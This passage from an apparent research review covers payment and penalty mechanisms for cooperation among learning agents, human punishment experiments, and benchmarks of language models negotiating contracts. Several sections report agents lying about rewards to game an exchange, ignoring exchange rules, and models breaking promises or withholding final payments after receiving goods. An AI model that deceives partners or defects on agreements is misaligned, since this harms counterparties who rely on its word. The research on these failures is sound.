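| MATE | Adds 4x per round when two agents cooperate; no change when one exploits the other |
| MEDIATE | The same as MATE, with a token the agents agree on |
| DRIVE | No change with two agents; can add reward with three or more |
| LASE | No change |
| Inequity aversion | Only removes reward |

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that MATE isn't budget-balanced and that the extra reward fundamentally changes the game. With a token of 1, two cooperators receive 4 more in total than the game's own payoffs, though mutual cooperation is worth only 2 more in total than mutual defection. An outsider who funded the tokens would therefore spend twice what cooperation gained. If the agents had to fund the tokens themselves, two cooperators would swap equal sums, and a lone defector would pay x to its victim. The payoffs would then be the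 same as when both players promise x for cooperation, so the token would have to be more than 1 to make cooperation strictly better. MATE's extra reward isn't needed in this game, though it makes cooperation look more attractive to a learner.

With two agents, each reply in DRIVE takes from one agent what it gives to the other, so the rule could run on real money, with a defector paying its victim 3. With three agents, one defector and two victims have rewards of 0, −3 and −3. The defector loses 3 but each victim gains 3, so the total rises from −6 to −3. To balance the budget, the victims would have to share a single payment of 3.

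LASE is the only one of these methods that always deducts gifts from the giver's reward. Even so, a formula rather than the agent sets the amount, and the agent's policy only adapts to the result.

### What does an agent gain by breaking the rule?

In DRIVE, the easiest way to avoid a penalty is not to send a request. A defector that stays silent gets no reply and keeps its reward of 0, while its victim keeps −3. Altmann and colleagues argue that silence gives no stable advantage, because the agent also loses the benefits of the exchange. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma the exchange has no benefits to lose, since replies between two cooperators are zero. Silence can still become unprofitable if the other agent keeps learning. That agent finds that cooperating with a silent defector yields −3 and defecting yields −2, so it defects too and both end up with −2. If the other agent's owner has stopped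 training it, the silent defector can go on collecting 0.

An agent can also lie about its rewards. A defector that reports −3 instead of 0 gets a reply of zero and escapes the penalty. The agent that replies can also gain by lying. If both agents cooperate and one claims an average of −5 instead of −1, it sends a reply of −4. The honest agent's reward falls from −1 to −5, and the liar's rises from −1 to 3. If the exchange transfers money, both sides profit by understating their rewards. If it only changes training signals, the liar gains no money but can still train its neighbour to behave as the liar wants.

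Altmann and colleagues recognise false replies as a weakness of DRIVE. They suggest that the method still works if most replies are truthful, but this seems too optimistic, because each agent uses the lowest reply and one sufficiently negative lie outweighs any number of honest answers. Using the lowest reply does protect against missing replies, since a defector that sends a request is penalised if even one harmed neighbour answers honestly. Altmann and colleagues analyse these cases mathematically and propose random audits as one possible safeguard.

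LASE has a different weakness. Each agent judges the others by how their actions affect its own reward from the game, before any gifts. A partner that cooperates but never gives therefore looks as helpful as one that does, and it continues to receive gifts. An agent that stops giving keeps everything it would have given, and the rule for setting shares doesn't penalise it.

Phan and colleagues ran experiments in which one agent broke MATE's rule. The agent either ignored the exchange completely, answered requests but never sent any, or sent requests but ignored the replies. Each deviation let it avoid the penalty for harming others. In Coin with four agents, all three deviations reduced the group's reward, and ignoring the exchange completely reduced it most. The groups still did better than ordinary learners. In Harvest with twelve agents, where agents communicate only with those they can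 see, the group's results were about the same as when everyone followed the rule.

These results show that MATE can survive one uncooperative member. Phan and colleagues report results only for the group as a whole, so we can't tell from them whether that member earned more than it would have by following the rule. If it did, the others would have reason to copy it, but the experiments never tested MATE with more than one rule-breaker at a time.

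### Could the rule be a condition of taking part?

A designer might reply that following the rule could be a condition of taking part. A company that runs a marketplace or a shared network could refuse entry to agents that don't use the exchange. An owner would then choose between following the rule and staying out, rather than between following it and being the only one to break it. If everyone inside cooperates, joining could well be worthwhile.

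The rule is therefore like a contract that every member accepts on entry, and someone still has to enforce it. A platform can check whether an agent sends messages in the right format, but it can't easily check whether the agent's owner used those messages in training or whether the rewards they contain are true. Phan and colleagues see MATE as useful in open systems that any agent can join without revealing private information, but compliance is especially hard to verify there.

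The condition would be easier to enforce if the exchange used real money. The platform could hold deposits and make the transfers itself, without needing to know how anyone trained their agents. It would still need evidence of who had cooperated, because agents could profit by misreporting their rewards. If it based payments on observed actions instead of reported rewards, the agents would no longer need DRIVE's exchange of rewards.

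## When do penalties work, and what do they cost?

An agent can penalize defection instead of paying for cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a player gains 1 by defecting, so a fine of slightly more than 1 makes cooperation the better choice, as would a payment of the same size. If both players credibly threaten such a fine, both cooperate and get 2 each, and neither has to carry out the threat.

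A player who rewards cooperation pays each time the other player cooperates, while a player who threatens a penalty pays only if the other player defects. Carrying out the penalty makes both players worse off. Suppose each player fines the other 1.1 for defecting and loses 1.1 itself by imposing the fine. If both still defect, their total payoff falls from 2 to −2.4.

A threat can also leave its target worse off than if nobody could make threats. If only one player can offer payments, that player can defect and pay the other to cooperate, keeping almost 2 while the other gets just over 1. With a credible threat of a fine, the same player could defect, pay nothing and get 3. The other player would cooperate to avoid the fine and get 0, compared with 1 under mutual defection. The later section on misuse discusses such threats further.

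Mistakes also do more harm with penalties than with payments, because a mistaken fine leaves both players worse off, while a mistaken payment only moves money from one to the other. If each player misreads the other's action 10% of the time, the fine has to be at least 1.25, by the same formula as for payments. Two players who always cooperate then each lose an average of 0.125 per round to mistaken fines and another 0.125 to imposing them. Together they lose 0.5 per round, a quarter of what they gain by cooperating. At an error rate of 25%, mistaken fines use up the whole gain.

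### Why would a selfish agent carry out a threat?

Fining a player who has already defected can't undo the damage, and it lowers the punisher's own payoff. A selfish agent that won't meet that player again therefore has no reason to impose the fine. The other player can foresee this, so the threat of a fine has no effect. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, extend this reasoning to games with a known number of rounds by working backwards from the last round, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

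The argument depends on punishment being costly and on players knowing when the game will end. Fehr and Gächter mention a 1989 model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen in which players can ostracise defectors. Selfish players then have reason to carry out a threat of ostracism, and they can sustain cooperation in every round but the last.

An owner could also make a threat credible by deploying an agent that punishes automatically. *Towards cooperation in learning games* describes one such agent, learning tit-for-tat. It learns to maximise an agreed measure of total welfare and punishes its counterpart when it detects that the counterpart has departed from this goal. The aim is a set of learning agents that no owner has a reason to replace. But an agent generally can't see its counterpart's policy, so it has to infer from behaviour whether the counterpart is still cooperating. A wrong inference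 could lead it to punish a cooperative partner.

In larger groups, even agents that would benefit from punishment may leave it to others. In the three-player public goods game from the second section, suppose one player keeps its money, and either of the others can pay 0.5 to fine it 0.5. If the fine persuades the free-rider to contribute in the next round, the punisher gets 0.5 from the contribution and breaks even. The third player gets the same 0.5 without paying for the fine. If the free-rider keeps contributing, punishing becomes profitable, but letting the third player do it is still more profitable. Researchers call this a second-order social dilemma. Fines that cost little to impose, like those in Cleanup, reduce the temptation but don't remove it, because an agent still saves the cost if another agent imposes the fine.

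### How people punish and reward one another

Fehr and Gächter tested whether people behave as this theory predicts. They put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. A student could keep a token or contribute it, in which case each of the four members received 0.4 tokens. If everyone contributed all their tokens, each would end with 32 instead of 20, but a selfish player would contribute nothing.

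In half the rounds, the students could then see what each member had contributed and assign one another up to ten punishment points. Each point cut the recipient's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group for ten rounds, while others joined a new group every round. The table shows their average contributions out of 20.

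| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round, 82.5% of students in the fixed groups contributed everything when they could punish, while 53% of the same students contributed nothing when they could not. The further a free-rider's contribution fell below the average of the others, the more heavily the others punished them. In the fixed groups, 89% of those punished for contributing less than the full amount contributed more in the next round.

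In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that couldn't, because they had to establish the threat. The fixed groups were ahead by the fourth round and earned about 20% more in the last. The changing groups took nine rounds to get ahead, and their final advantage was about 10%. Agents that will meet only a few times therefore lose more from punishment than they gain, unless they already expect one another to carry out their threats.

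Fehr and Gächter argue that anger makes people willing to punish. In a questionnaire, people imagined a group in which three members each contributed 14 to 18 tokens and the fourth contributed 2. On average, they rated their negative feelings towards the fourth at 5.7 out of 7. People also punished in a version where no two participants ever met twice, so they couldn't have been hoping for better treatment later.

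This limits what we can infer about software agents from the experiment. Contributions rose as soon as punishment became possible, apparently because participants expected others to punish. Fehr and Gächter point out that this immediate rise is hard to explain with learning models that assume purely selfish preferences. Agents that care only about their own reward lack the motive that made the threat of punishment credible, and they would have to learn from experience that defection leads to punishment.

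### Do penalties work better than rewards?

Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, compared the two directly. They also used groups of four. Each participant had six tokens per round, worth 10 cents each if kept and 5 cents to every member if contributed. After ten ordinary rounds, participants in three of the four conditions received six extra tokens in each round, which they could keep or use on one another:

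- In the sanction condition, a participant could give up 10 cents to take 10 cents from someone else.
- In the reward condition, a participant could give 10 cents to someone else.
- In the combined condition, a participant could do either.

Nine groups played under each condition, including a baseline with neither rewards nor sanctions. Rewards alone raised contributions at first, but contributions later fell below the baseline. Sanctions alone kept contributions above the baseline. At first the sanctions cost more than the extra contributions were worth, and groups benefited only in later rounds, when the threat of sanctions seemed to be enough to keep contributions up. Groups with both options had the highest contributions and earnings.

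Participants used rewards more often than sanctions in the early rounds, but rewards declined faster. Sefton and colleagues note that people have to keep giving rewards to meet the expectations that sustain cooperation, while a threat of sanctions that works doesn't have to be carried out. Sanctions also let contributors reduce the earnings lead of those who contributed less.

However, this experiment doesn't show that penalties are better than every kind of payment, because its rewards were gifts that nobody had promised and anyone could stop giving. Charness and colleagues tested binding offers of payment, which raised cooperation substantially in all three of their games. A fairer comparison would test binding payments against binding penalties.

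### When people punish cooperators

Participants in these experiments can punish anyone, not only free-riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods experiments with 16 comparable participant groups around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* contrasts students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich, who soon learned to benefit from cooperation, with students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, many of whom paid to punish people more generous than themselves.

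In some places, people punished cooperators often enough to cancel the benefit of allowing punishment. Herrmann and colleagues found that punishment of cooperators was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. They conclude that the option to punish helps only where social norms of cooperation are strong.

Fehr and Gächter's questionnaire suggests several reasons for such punishment. Some people may want to earn more than others, even if it reduces their own earnings. Free-riders may punish cooperators because they expect cooperators to punish them. Others may want revenge for an earlier punishment but not know who was responsible. A software agent would have the first motive, even without feeling spite, if its objective were to outperform its competitors.

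### Agents that learn to fine one another

In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021) give selfish agents a reason to punish by giving the fine to the punisher. Each agent chooses whether to cooperate and may also name an action to penalise. If its partner took that action, the partner transfers a fixed amount of reward to the agent. In larger groups, agents penalise each other in random pairs, so the number of options doesn't grow with the group. Fines leave total reward unchanged, and agents lose no reward by punishing.

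Schmid and colleagues trained independent Q-learners on a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting gained a player 0.5 and the fine was 2. Over 100 runs, agents consistently settled on mutual cooperation after about 500 rounds, whereas without fines some runs ended in mutual defection. When the researchers replaced the fine with a reward, learning became less stable. Some reward sizes increased cooperation, and others produced little or no cooperation.

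They then tested groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents in a public goods game with a multiplier of 2. Cooperation exceeded 90% at every group size. Contributing cost an agent less than 1, but the largest fines ranged from 70 in the smallest group to 300 in the largest. If fines were paid in real money, an agent that earns 1 per round when everybody cooperates couldn't pay 300.

The larger problem is that agents may fine their partners for cooperating. When almost everybody cooperates, this is more profitable than fining defectors, because there are hardly any defectors left. Schmid and colleagues studied 64 agents with a fine of 160. By the end of training, about 50 cooperated and tried to fine defectors, about 10 cooperated and tried to fine cooperators, and about 4 defected and tried to fine cooperators.

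In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, with a fine of 2, mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium under this rule. If both players cooperate, each can earn 2 more by fining the other for cooperating, and the other then does better by defecting. In equilibrium, each player chooses at random, cooperating half the time and naming defection as the action to penalise three quarters of the time. The average total payoff is 3, halfway between the 2 from mutual defection and the 4 from mutual cooperation.

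Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that the game with fines has no stable equilibrium. They suggest their learners settled on cooperation because the learners explored less as training went on. Agents that kept looking for better strategies might therefore not stay cooperative.

In groups of 16, agents that could impose fines eventually earned more than those that couldn't, whatever the mix of the two. Owners would therefore want their agents to have this power. But since fines only move money between agents, much of the advantage probably came at the expense of agents that couldn't fine anyone in return.

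### Learning what the group disapproves of

Du and colleagues define a norm as a collective pattern of behaviour supported by a shared pattern of sanctioning. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) designed agents that learn the sanctioning pattern from a public record. Whenever one agent is close enough to punish another, the record shows what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished. Unlike in DRIVE from the previous section, agents don't have to reveal their rewards. People could take part too, for example by honking at a self-driving car or leaving a one-star review.

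Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent gets a small extra reward if it punishes when the classifier predicts that the group would punish, and a penalty twice that size if it punishes at other times. It gets neither if it doesn't punish. This encourages agents to copy any pattern of punishment that emerges from their early random behaviour.

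Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method in two games where agents had to agree on what kind of work to do as well as share the work. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster when there is more of it. Half the agents prefer red and half green. In the other game, a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, apples grow only if agents clean one kind more than the other. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it last did, or that it has been eating without working. Agents punish with a beam that freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards removes the target for 25 steps and lowers its reward by 10.

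Over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of Cleanup, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than ordinary learners, even after subtracting the penalties they received. The total amount of punishment stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in Cleanup, so the improvement must have come from a change in when agents punished. The threat of punishment never became strong enough to make punishing unnecessary, whereas it seems to have done so in the later rounds of Sefton and colleagues' experiment.

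Agents also can't learn from the record whether a norm is good. If they happened to plant many blue berries early on, they punished those who planted other colours and ended up with a blue field, which none of them preferred. They resembled the human groups that punished cooperators, except that they had no hostile motive and were copying an early accident.

Agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents that used the public record. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, earnings rose quickly and then declined, so Vinitsky and colleagues froze the classifiers after an early stage. They suspect that a classifier stops recognising behaviour the group disapproves of once that behaviour has nearly disappeared, or that it learns from mistaken punishments of cooperators. A frozen classifier avoids this but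 can't adapt if the norm later changes.

Practice may help agents keep a norm. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) trained agents in an environment where eating certain berries was taboo and left a visible mark on the eater. Agents got better at punishing marked players over time. When there were twice as many taboo berries, agents broke and enforced the rule more often early in training, and later ate fewer taboo berries.

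Vinitsky and colleagues' agents are rewarded by their designer for punishing, so they don't leave punishment to others. An owner could remove that reward from its own agent and let other agents bear the burden of enforcement. The method therefore shows how agents can agree on what to punish, but not why a selfish owner would want its agent to help punish.

### How can groups waste less on penalties?

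The work the Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund includes infrastructure for decentralised norm enforcement and ways to make sanctions less wasteful. Several familiar arrangements could help, and the running examples show what each would require.

Graduated sanctions begin with a warning or a small fine and increase if the offence continues. Suppose players in the Prisoner's Dilemma misread each other 10% of the time, so they judge rounds in pairs and impose a fine only if both rounds look like defection. A fine of 2.5 is enough to deter a player from defecting twice, and a player who cooperates throughout loses only 0.025 per pair of rounds to mistaken fines. With a separate fine of 1.25 for each round, the same player would lose 0.25 per pair. However, judging rounds in pairs lets a player defect in one round of each pair with little risk. The rule also needs reliable identities, because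 an agent that can change its name can claim to be a first offender each time.

If the defector pays its fine to the victim, the group loses only the cost of enforcement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fine of 2 would leave a lone defector with 1 and its victim with 2, the same as the victim would have had from mutual cooperation. But Schmid and colleagues' experiment shows the risk of letting an agent both profit from a fine and decide when to impose it. The victim needs to prove the defection with evidence it can't fake. When nobody can tell who defected, Holmstrom's theorem about teams applies, and fines that stay within the group can't generally produce full effort.

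A deposit held in escrow, as suggested earlier for contracts, makes the penalty credible because nobody has to pay to punish a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would have to deposit slightly more than 1. The holder must be trustworthy and shouldn't keep forfeited deposits, since it would then profit from declaring a defection. Deposits also tie up money even when everyone cooperates. An agent that deals with 100 partners at once would have more than 100 locked away.

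Groups can also pool the cost of enforcement by paying a common enforcer in advance. In the three-player public goods game, full contribution raises the total from 3 to 4.5, so the players could spend up to 1.5 per round on enforcement and be no worse off. If the enforcer costs 0.3, each player pays 0.1. A selfish player would still prefer the other two to pay, so the group must make payment a condition of taking part. The players also have to pay the enforcer even when everyone complies, so they lose some of the advantage threats have over rewards.

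People seem to cooperate more when they can choose their own incentives. In *Choosing the carrot or the stick?*, Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2008) let members of a public goods group decide whether to add the option of rewarding or punishing one another, and found that having this choice greatly increased cooperation. Selfish agents might not cooperate more just because they were given a choice, but a vote before play would let them reject a penalty system they expected to leave them worse off.

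## Do language-model agents cooperate when they can pay each other?

Most of the learning agents in earlier sections needed hundreds or thousands of rounds before payments or penalties changed their behaviour. A language model can read a description of a payment and respond to it the first time, and can also write the terms. *CoopEval* tests how well models do both by having them play the same games with and without contracts.

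### How the models make a contract

The benchmark tests six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning as two. The others are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The instructions tell each model to maximise its own points. They don't name the games, and they label the actions A0, A1 and so on, to make it harder for a model to recall a textbook answer. Even so, in one published transcript Gemini identified the Prisoner's Dilemma from its payoffs.

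Two of the four games are the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section and the three-player public goods game from the second. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2. If both name 5, each gets 5, but either could get 6 by naming 4 instead. The same reasoning applies at 4 and 3, so it leads both players to name 2 and get 2 points each.

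In the Trust Game, the first player decides whether to hand over money for the second to invest, and the second decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the first hands over the money and the second shares. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the first gets nothing. If neither cooperates, both get 4.

Before playing, the models go through three steps:

1. Each model proposes a contract, which is a list with one whole number for each action. A positive number is what a player receives from the others for taking that action, and a negative number is what it pays them.
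2. The models vote for as many of the proposals as they like. The one with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random.
3. Each model decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if everyone signs.

One contract in the benchmark's sample prompts pays a player 5 for cooperating and charges it 8 for defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would produce these payoffs:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
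|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 13, −10 |
| **Row player defects** | −10, 13 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant by a wide margin, because the two payments differ by 13 and a difference of just over 1 would have been enough. The payments cancel if both players cooperate, but a player who defects by mistake loses far more than it could have lost in the original game.

### What theory predicts

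The researchers compare contracts with three other arrangements. With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players change partners each round and see records of past play. With mediation, players can let a third party choose for them according to a published plan, such as cooperating if both players delegate and defecting if only one does.

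They prove that under each of the four arrangements, the players can reach the payoffs of any outcome they all strictly prefer to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, and can do so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. With contracts, every player proposes the same one, under which anyone who plays its part in the desired outcome collects a large sum from each of the others. The players sign only this contract, and if it fails, they return to the original Nash equilibrium. Once the contract is in force, playing its part is each player's dominant action, and the payments cancel if everyone complies.

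Repetition and reputation also support cooperation only if the chance of another round is high enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 immediately. If its partner then defects forever, the first defector loses 1 in each later round. With a continuation probability of 80%, there are four later rounds on average, for an average loss of 4. The proof assumes that players can see the full history, but in the experiments they saw only the last three rounds. For that case, the paper proves the weaker result that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium.

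The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will choose. Under every arrangement, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject any contract, so the theory is consistent with both complete success and complete failure.

### How far practice falls short

Every combination of models played each game three times under each arrangement except reputation, which required a larger pool of partners. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. The researchers scaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates. The single-game columns in this table show the reported payoffs on the same scale.

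| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
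| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, each act of cooperation adds the same amount to the total, so the score equals the share of choices that were cooperative. In the Trust Game, the total is 20 whenever the first player hands over the money, whether or not the second shares the returns, so a high score is evidence of investment but not of sharing.

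Contracts have the highest average, but nearly all of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. The two are close in the other three games, and mediation is slightly ahead in the Trust Game. The margins of error on the two averages also overlap slightly. The evidence that both work well is therefore stronger than the evidence that contracts are better in general.

Without any mechanism, the models almost always defected, except for GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games and contributed about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Other models can behave very differently. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and found that each either cooperated far more than the 20% to 50% usual in studies of people or never cooperated.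 Human experiments with payments, like those of Andreoni and Varian, are therefore a poor guide to how a particular model will behave.

Reputation did much worse than contracts, although both can support cooperation in theory. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the difference depends on how easily a model can see what the arrangement changes. A contract states the new payoffs, and once it is signed the best action is usually obvious. With reputation, a model has to interpret a history and guess how future partners will judge its choices. Models given the longer records did worse, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

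Tewolde also stresses that the benchmark tests only one or two versions of each arrangement. Reputation might have done better if the models had been able to agree on how to judge one another's records, and contracts might have done worse without the vote. The ranking therefore applies to these designs.

To find out why models cooperated, the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify the reasoning that the models wrote before acting. The most common reasons were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. Hardly any of the reasoning mentioned fairness or social norms. This fits the idea that contracts work by changing incentives. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its choice, and GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested.

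### Where contracts succeeded and failed

Most of the contracts were well designed. In the public goods game, 94% of proposals made cooperation weakly dominant (never worse than defecting and sometimes better). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% did, and the shortfall came from Qwen, whose contracts generally made mutual cooperation an equilibrium without making cooperation dominant. In this game, that happens only if the payments for the two actions differ by exactly 1, which leaves a player indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

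The Trust Game was harder. Claude's proposals made cooperation stable 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. This may be because the game requires larger payments. The second player gains 10 by keeping the returns, so the payments for cooperating and defecting must differ by at least 10. A contract that pays 5 for cooperating and charges nothing for defecting would work in the Prisoner's Dilemma but fail here.

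Voting made up for many of the bad proposals. In most games, the players unanimously approved at least one contract 70% to 90% of the time, and all of them signed the winning contract even more often. One model that could write a good contract was often enough, because the others only had to recognise it. The Trust Game was again the exception, with fewer unanimously approved contracts.

Some models still defected under a good contract. GPT-4o was especially erratic. In other parts of the benchmark, it sometimes identified a dominant action but then chose at random in order to remain unpredictable. Such behaviour leads to large losses when payments are large. Under the sample contract above, a model that defects alone ends with −10, and its partner gets 13.

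Contracts can also add unnecessary complexity. In a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and is worth 5 to each player, average payoffs were 4.3 with contracts and at least 4.9 with either form of reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen averaged only about 3.5 with contracts, roughly what they got with no mechanism.

### Which models gained, and what happens under selection?

Because contracts move points between players, a model can score above 1 by collecting payments from others. The first column below gives each model's score if it is equally likely to meet any of the six models. The second gives its score after simulated selection.

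| Model | Score with contracts | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.37 |

In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, which is surprisingly low for a model that wrote some of the best contracts. It would have had 1 point if nobody had contributed, and it averaged 1.04 in the same game without contracts. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Its score varied so much between runs that a few contracts that lost it many points may explain the low average.

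Another contract in the sample prompts shows how this could happen. It charges a player 2 for cooperating and pays it 5 for defecting. An agent can refuse a contract, but a model that didn't recognise this one as a bad deal might sign it. If it then cooperated with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would end with −7, instead of the 0 it would get without a contract.

The selection process, called replicator dynamics, imitates a market in which users switch to whichever model earns the most. Each model starts with one sixth of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, its share changes according to

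new share of i = (share of i × e^(0.1uᵢ)) / Σⱼ (share of j × e^(0.1uⱼ)),

where uᵢ is model i's average payoff against the current population. If one model earns 1 point more than another, its share grows by about 10.5% per step relative to the other's. As the shares change, so do the payoffs, because each model now meets a different mix of partners.

Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperates, and the average score falls from 0.072 to 0.021. With contracts, the score rises from 0.801 to 0.999 because models that sign good contracts and then cooperate earn more. Scores reach 0.992 with repetition and 1.000 with mediation. Claude also does better after selection because fewer of its partners defect.

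A model that profits from others' mistakes may not keep its advantage. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen's payoff fell from second-highest in the population at the start to second-lowest by the end.

This is encouraging for the first of the Cooperative AI Foundation's tests, high social welfare, and some evidence on the other two. Owners who choose the most profitable of these six models would tend to choose one that cooperates. But selection here can only change how common each model is, so it can't produce a new agent that has learned to write misleading contracts or to exploit a partner as trusting as Claude. Tewolde lists stronger and deliberately exploitative agents among the cases still to be tested.

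### What deals do models make when the terms can be unequal?

*CoopEval* uses contracts that apply the same payments to every player. This avoids one of the main conflicts in contracting, because no player in a symmetric game can write terms that favour itself. The contracts also have no fixed fee, which the proposer in Haupt and colleagues' model could use to take nearly all the gain. In most of the games, a model has only two numbers to choose, which is much easier than searching the general contracts on which MOCA failed.

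In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) gave models more freedom. In their benchmark, CT-Bench, two players cross a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares. To enter a square, a player must use up a chip of the same colour. Apart from a few green chips for neutral squares, one player starts with only red chips and the other with only blue. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, while a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing.

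On some boards both players need help, while on others only the blue player does, because the red player can reach the goal alone. Suppose the blue player needs one red chip. The red player loses 5 points by giving it up, and the blue player gains more than 20 by reaching the goal. Any payment between 5 and 20 points would leave both better off.

Wyse and colleagues first let the players make unenforced promises to cover each other's moves. The players broke 32% of these promises on average, but the rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. On the boards where only one player needed help, no model ever left both players better off than they would have been on their own.

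The researchers then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game:

- **Coded trades** list the squares that each player will pay for, and software makes the transfers automatically.
- **Trades in ordinary language** use the negotiation itself as the contract. Another language model reads it on each turn and decides whether it covers the move.
- **Side payments** transfer up to 20 of a player's points to the other player if it reaches the goal.

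Coded trades raised the players' joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract. With trades in ordinary language, both reached it only 46% of the time, even though the two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares. The contracts rarely covered everything the players needed, and players with an ordinary-language contract made fewer additional deals. When they turned down an additional deal, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time. A vague agreement may have led them to think they had already solved the problem.

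Side payments produced the most unequal terms. On 39% of the boards where only one player needed help, the contract promised points to just one player, and for the Qwen models this rose to 74%. A red player who made a take-it-or-leave-it offer secured an average of 7.4 points more than it promised, as theory would suggest for a strong proposer. With coded trades, by contrast, both players covered the same number of squares in 49% of the contracts on these boards. The weaker player's reward rose by 68%, while the stronger player's didn't change significantly.

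So the form of a contract affects who benefits from it, and models don't always use their bargaining power. An owner also can't rely on a model to divide the gain as a person would. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, only one of the twelve models matched the average human offer of about 40% of the sum in the ultimatum game.

The models accepted 86% of contracts, though Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 67%. However, every game paired a model with a copy of itself, and most combinations of model, board and contract had only one run. The results provide little evidence of how a model would fare against a tougher negotiator from another company.

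### What happens when nobody enforces the contract?

In *CoopEval*, software carries out every payment. In CT-Bench, a player that can't deliver a chip it owes under a coded contract gets zero points. The models in both benchmarks also know the exact rules and payoffs. Enforcement, rules and payoffs are less certain in real agreements, and Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) tested newer models under such uncertainty in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*.

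Their benchmark, ContractSim, has a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over eleven weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. The supplier faces changing prices, spoiled ingredients and lost shipments that the customer can't see. Nobody enforces the agreement, and the two can't renegotiate. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash played both roles and were told to maximise their own utility.

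The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts were expected to leave at least one side worse off than no deal. When outcomes involved no randomness, the deals were fairly efficient. In one of the two most unpredictable settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple negotiating program did better. It started with a high target and lowered it as the deadline approached, without revealing its private information. The models included clauses for shortages or lost deliveries only when the researchers prompted them to.

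Sajja and Zimmermann then gave the models ready-made contracts and paired them with a program that kept its side of the deal as long as the model did. Models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the 90% rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini in 16%.

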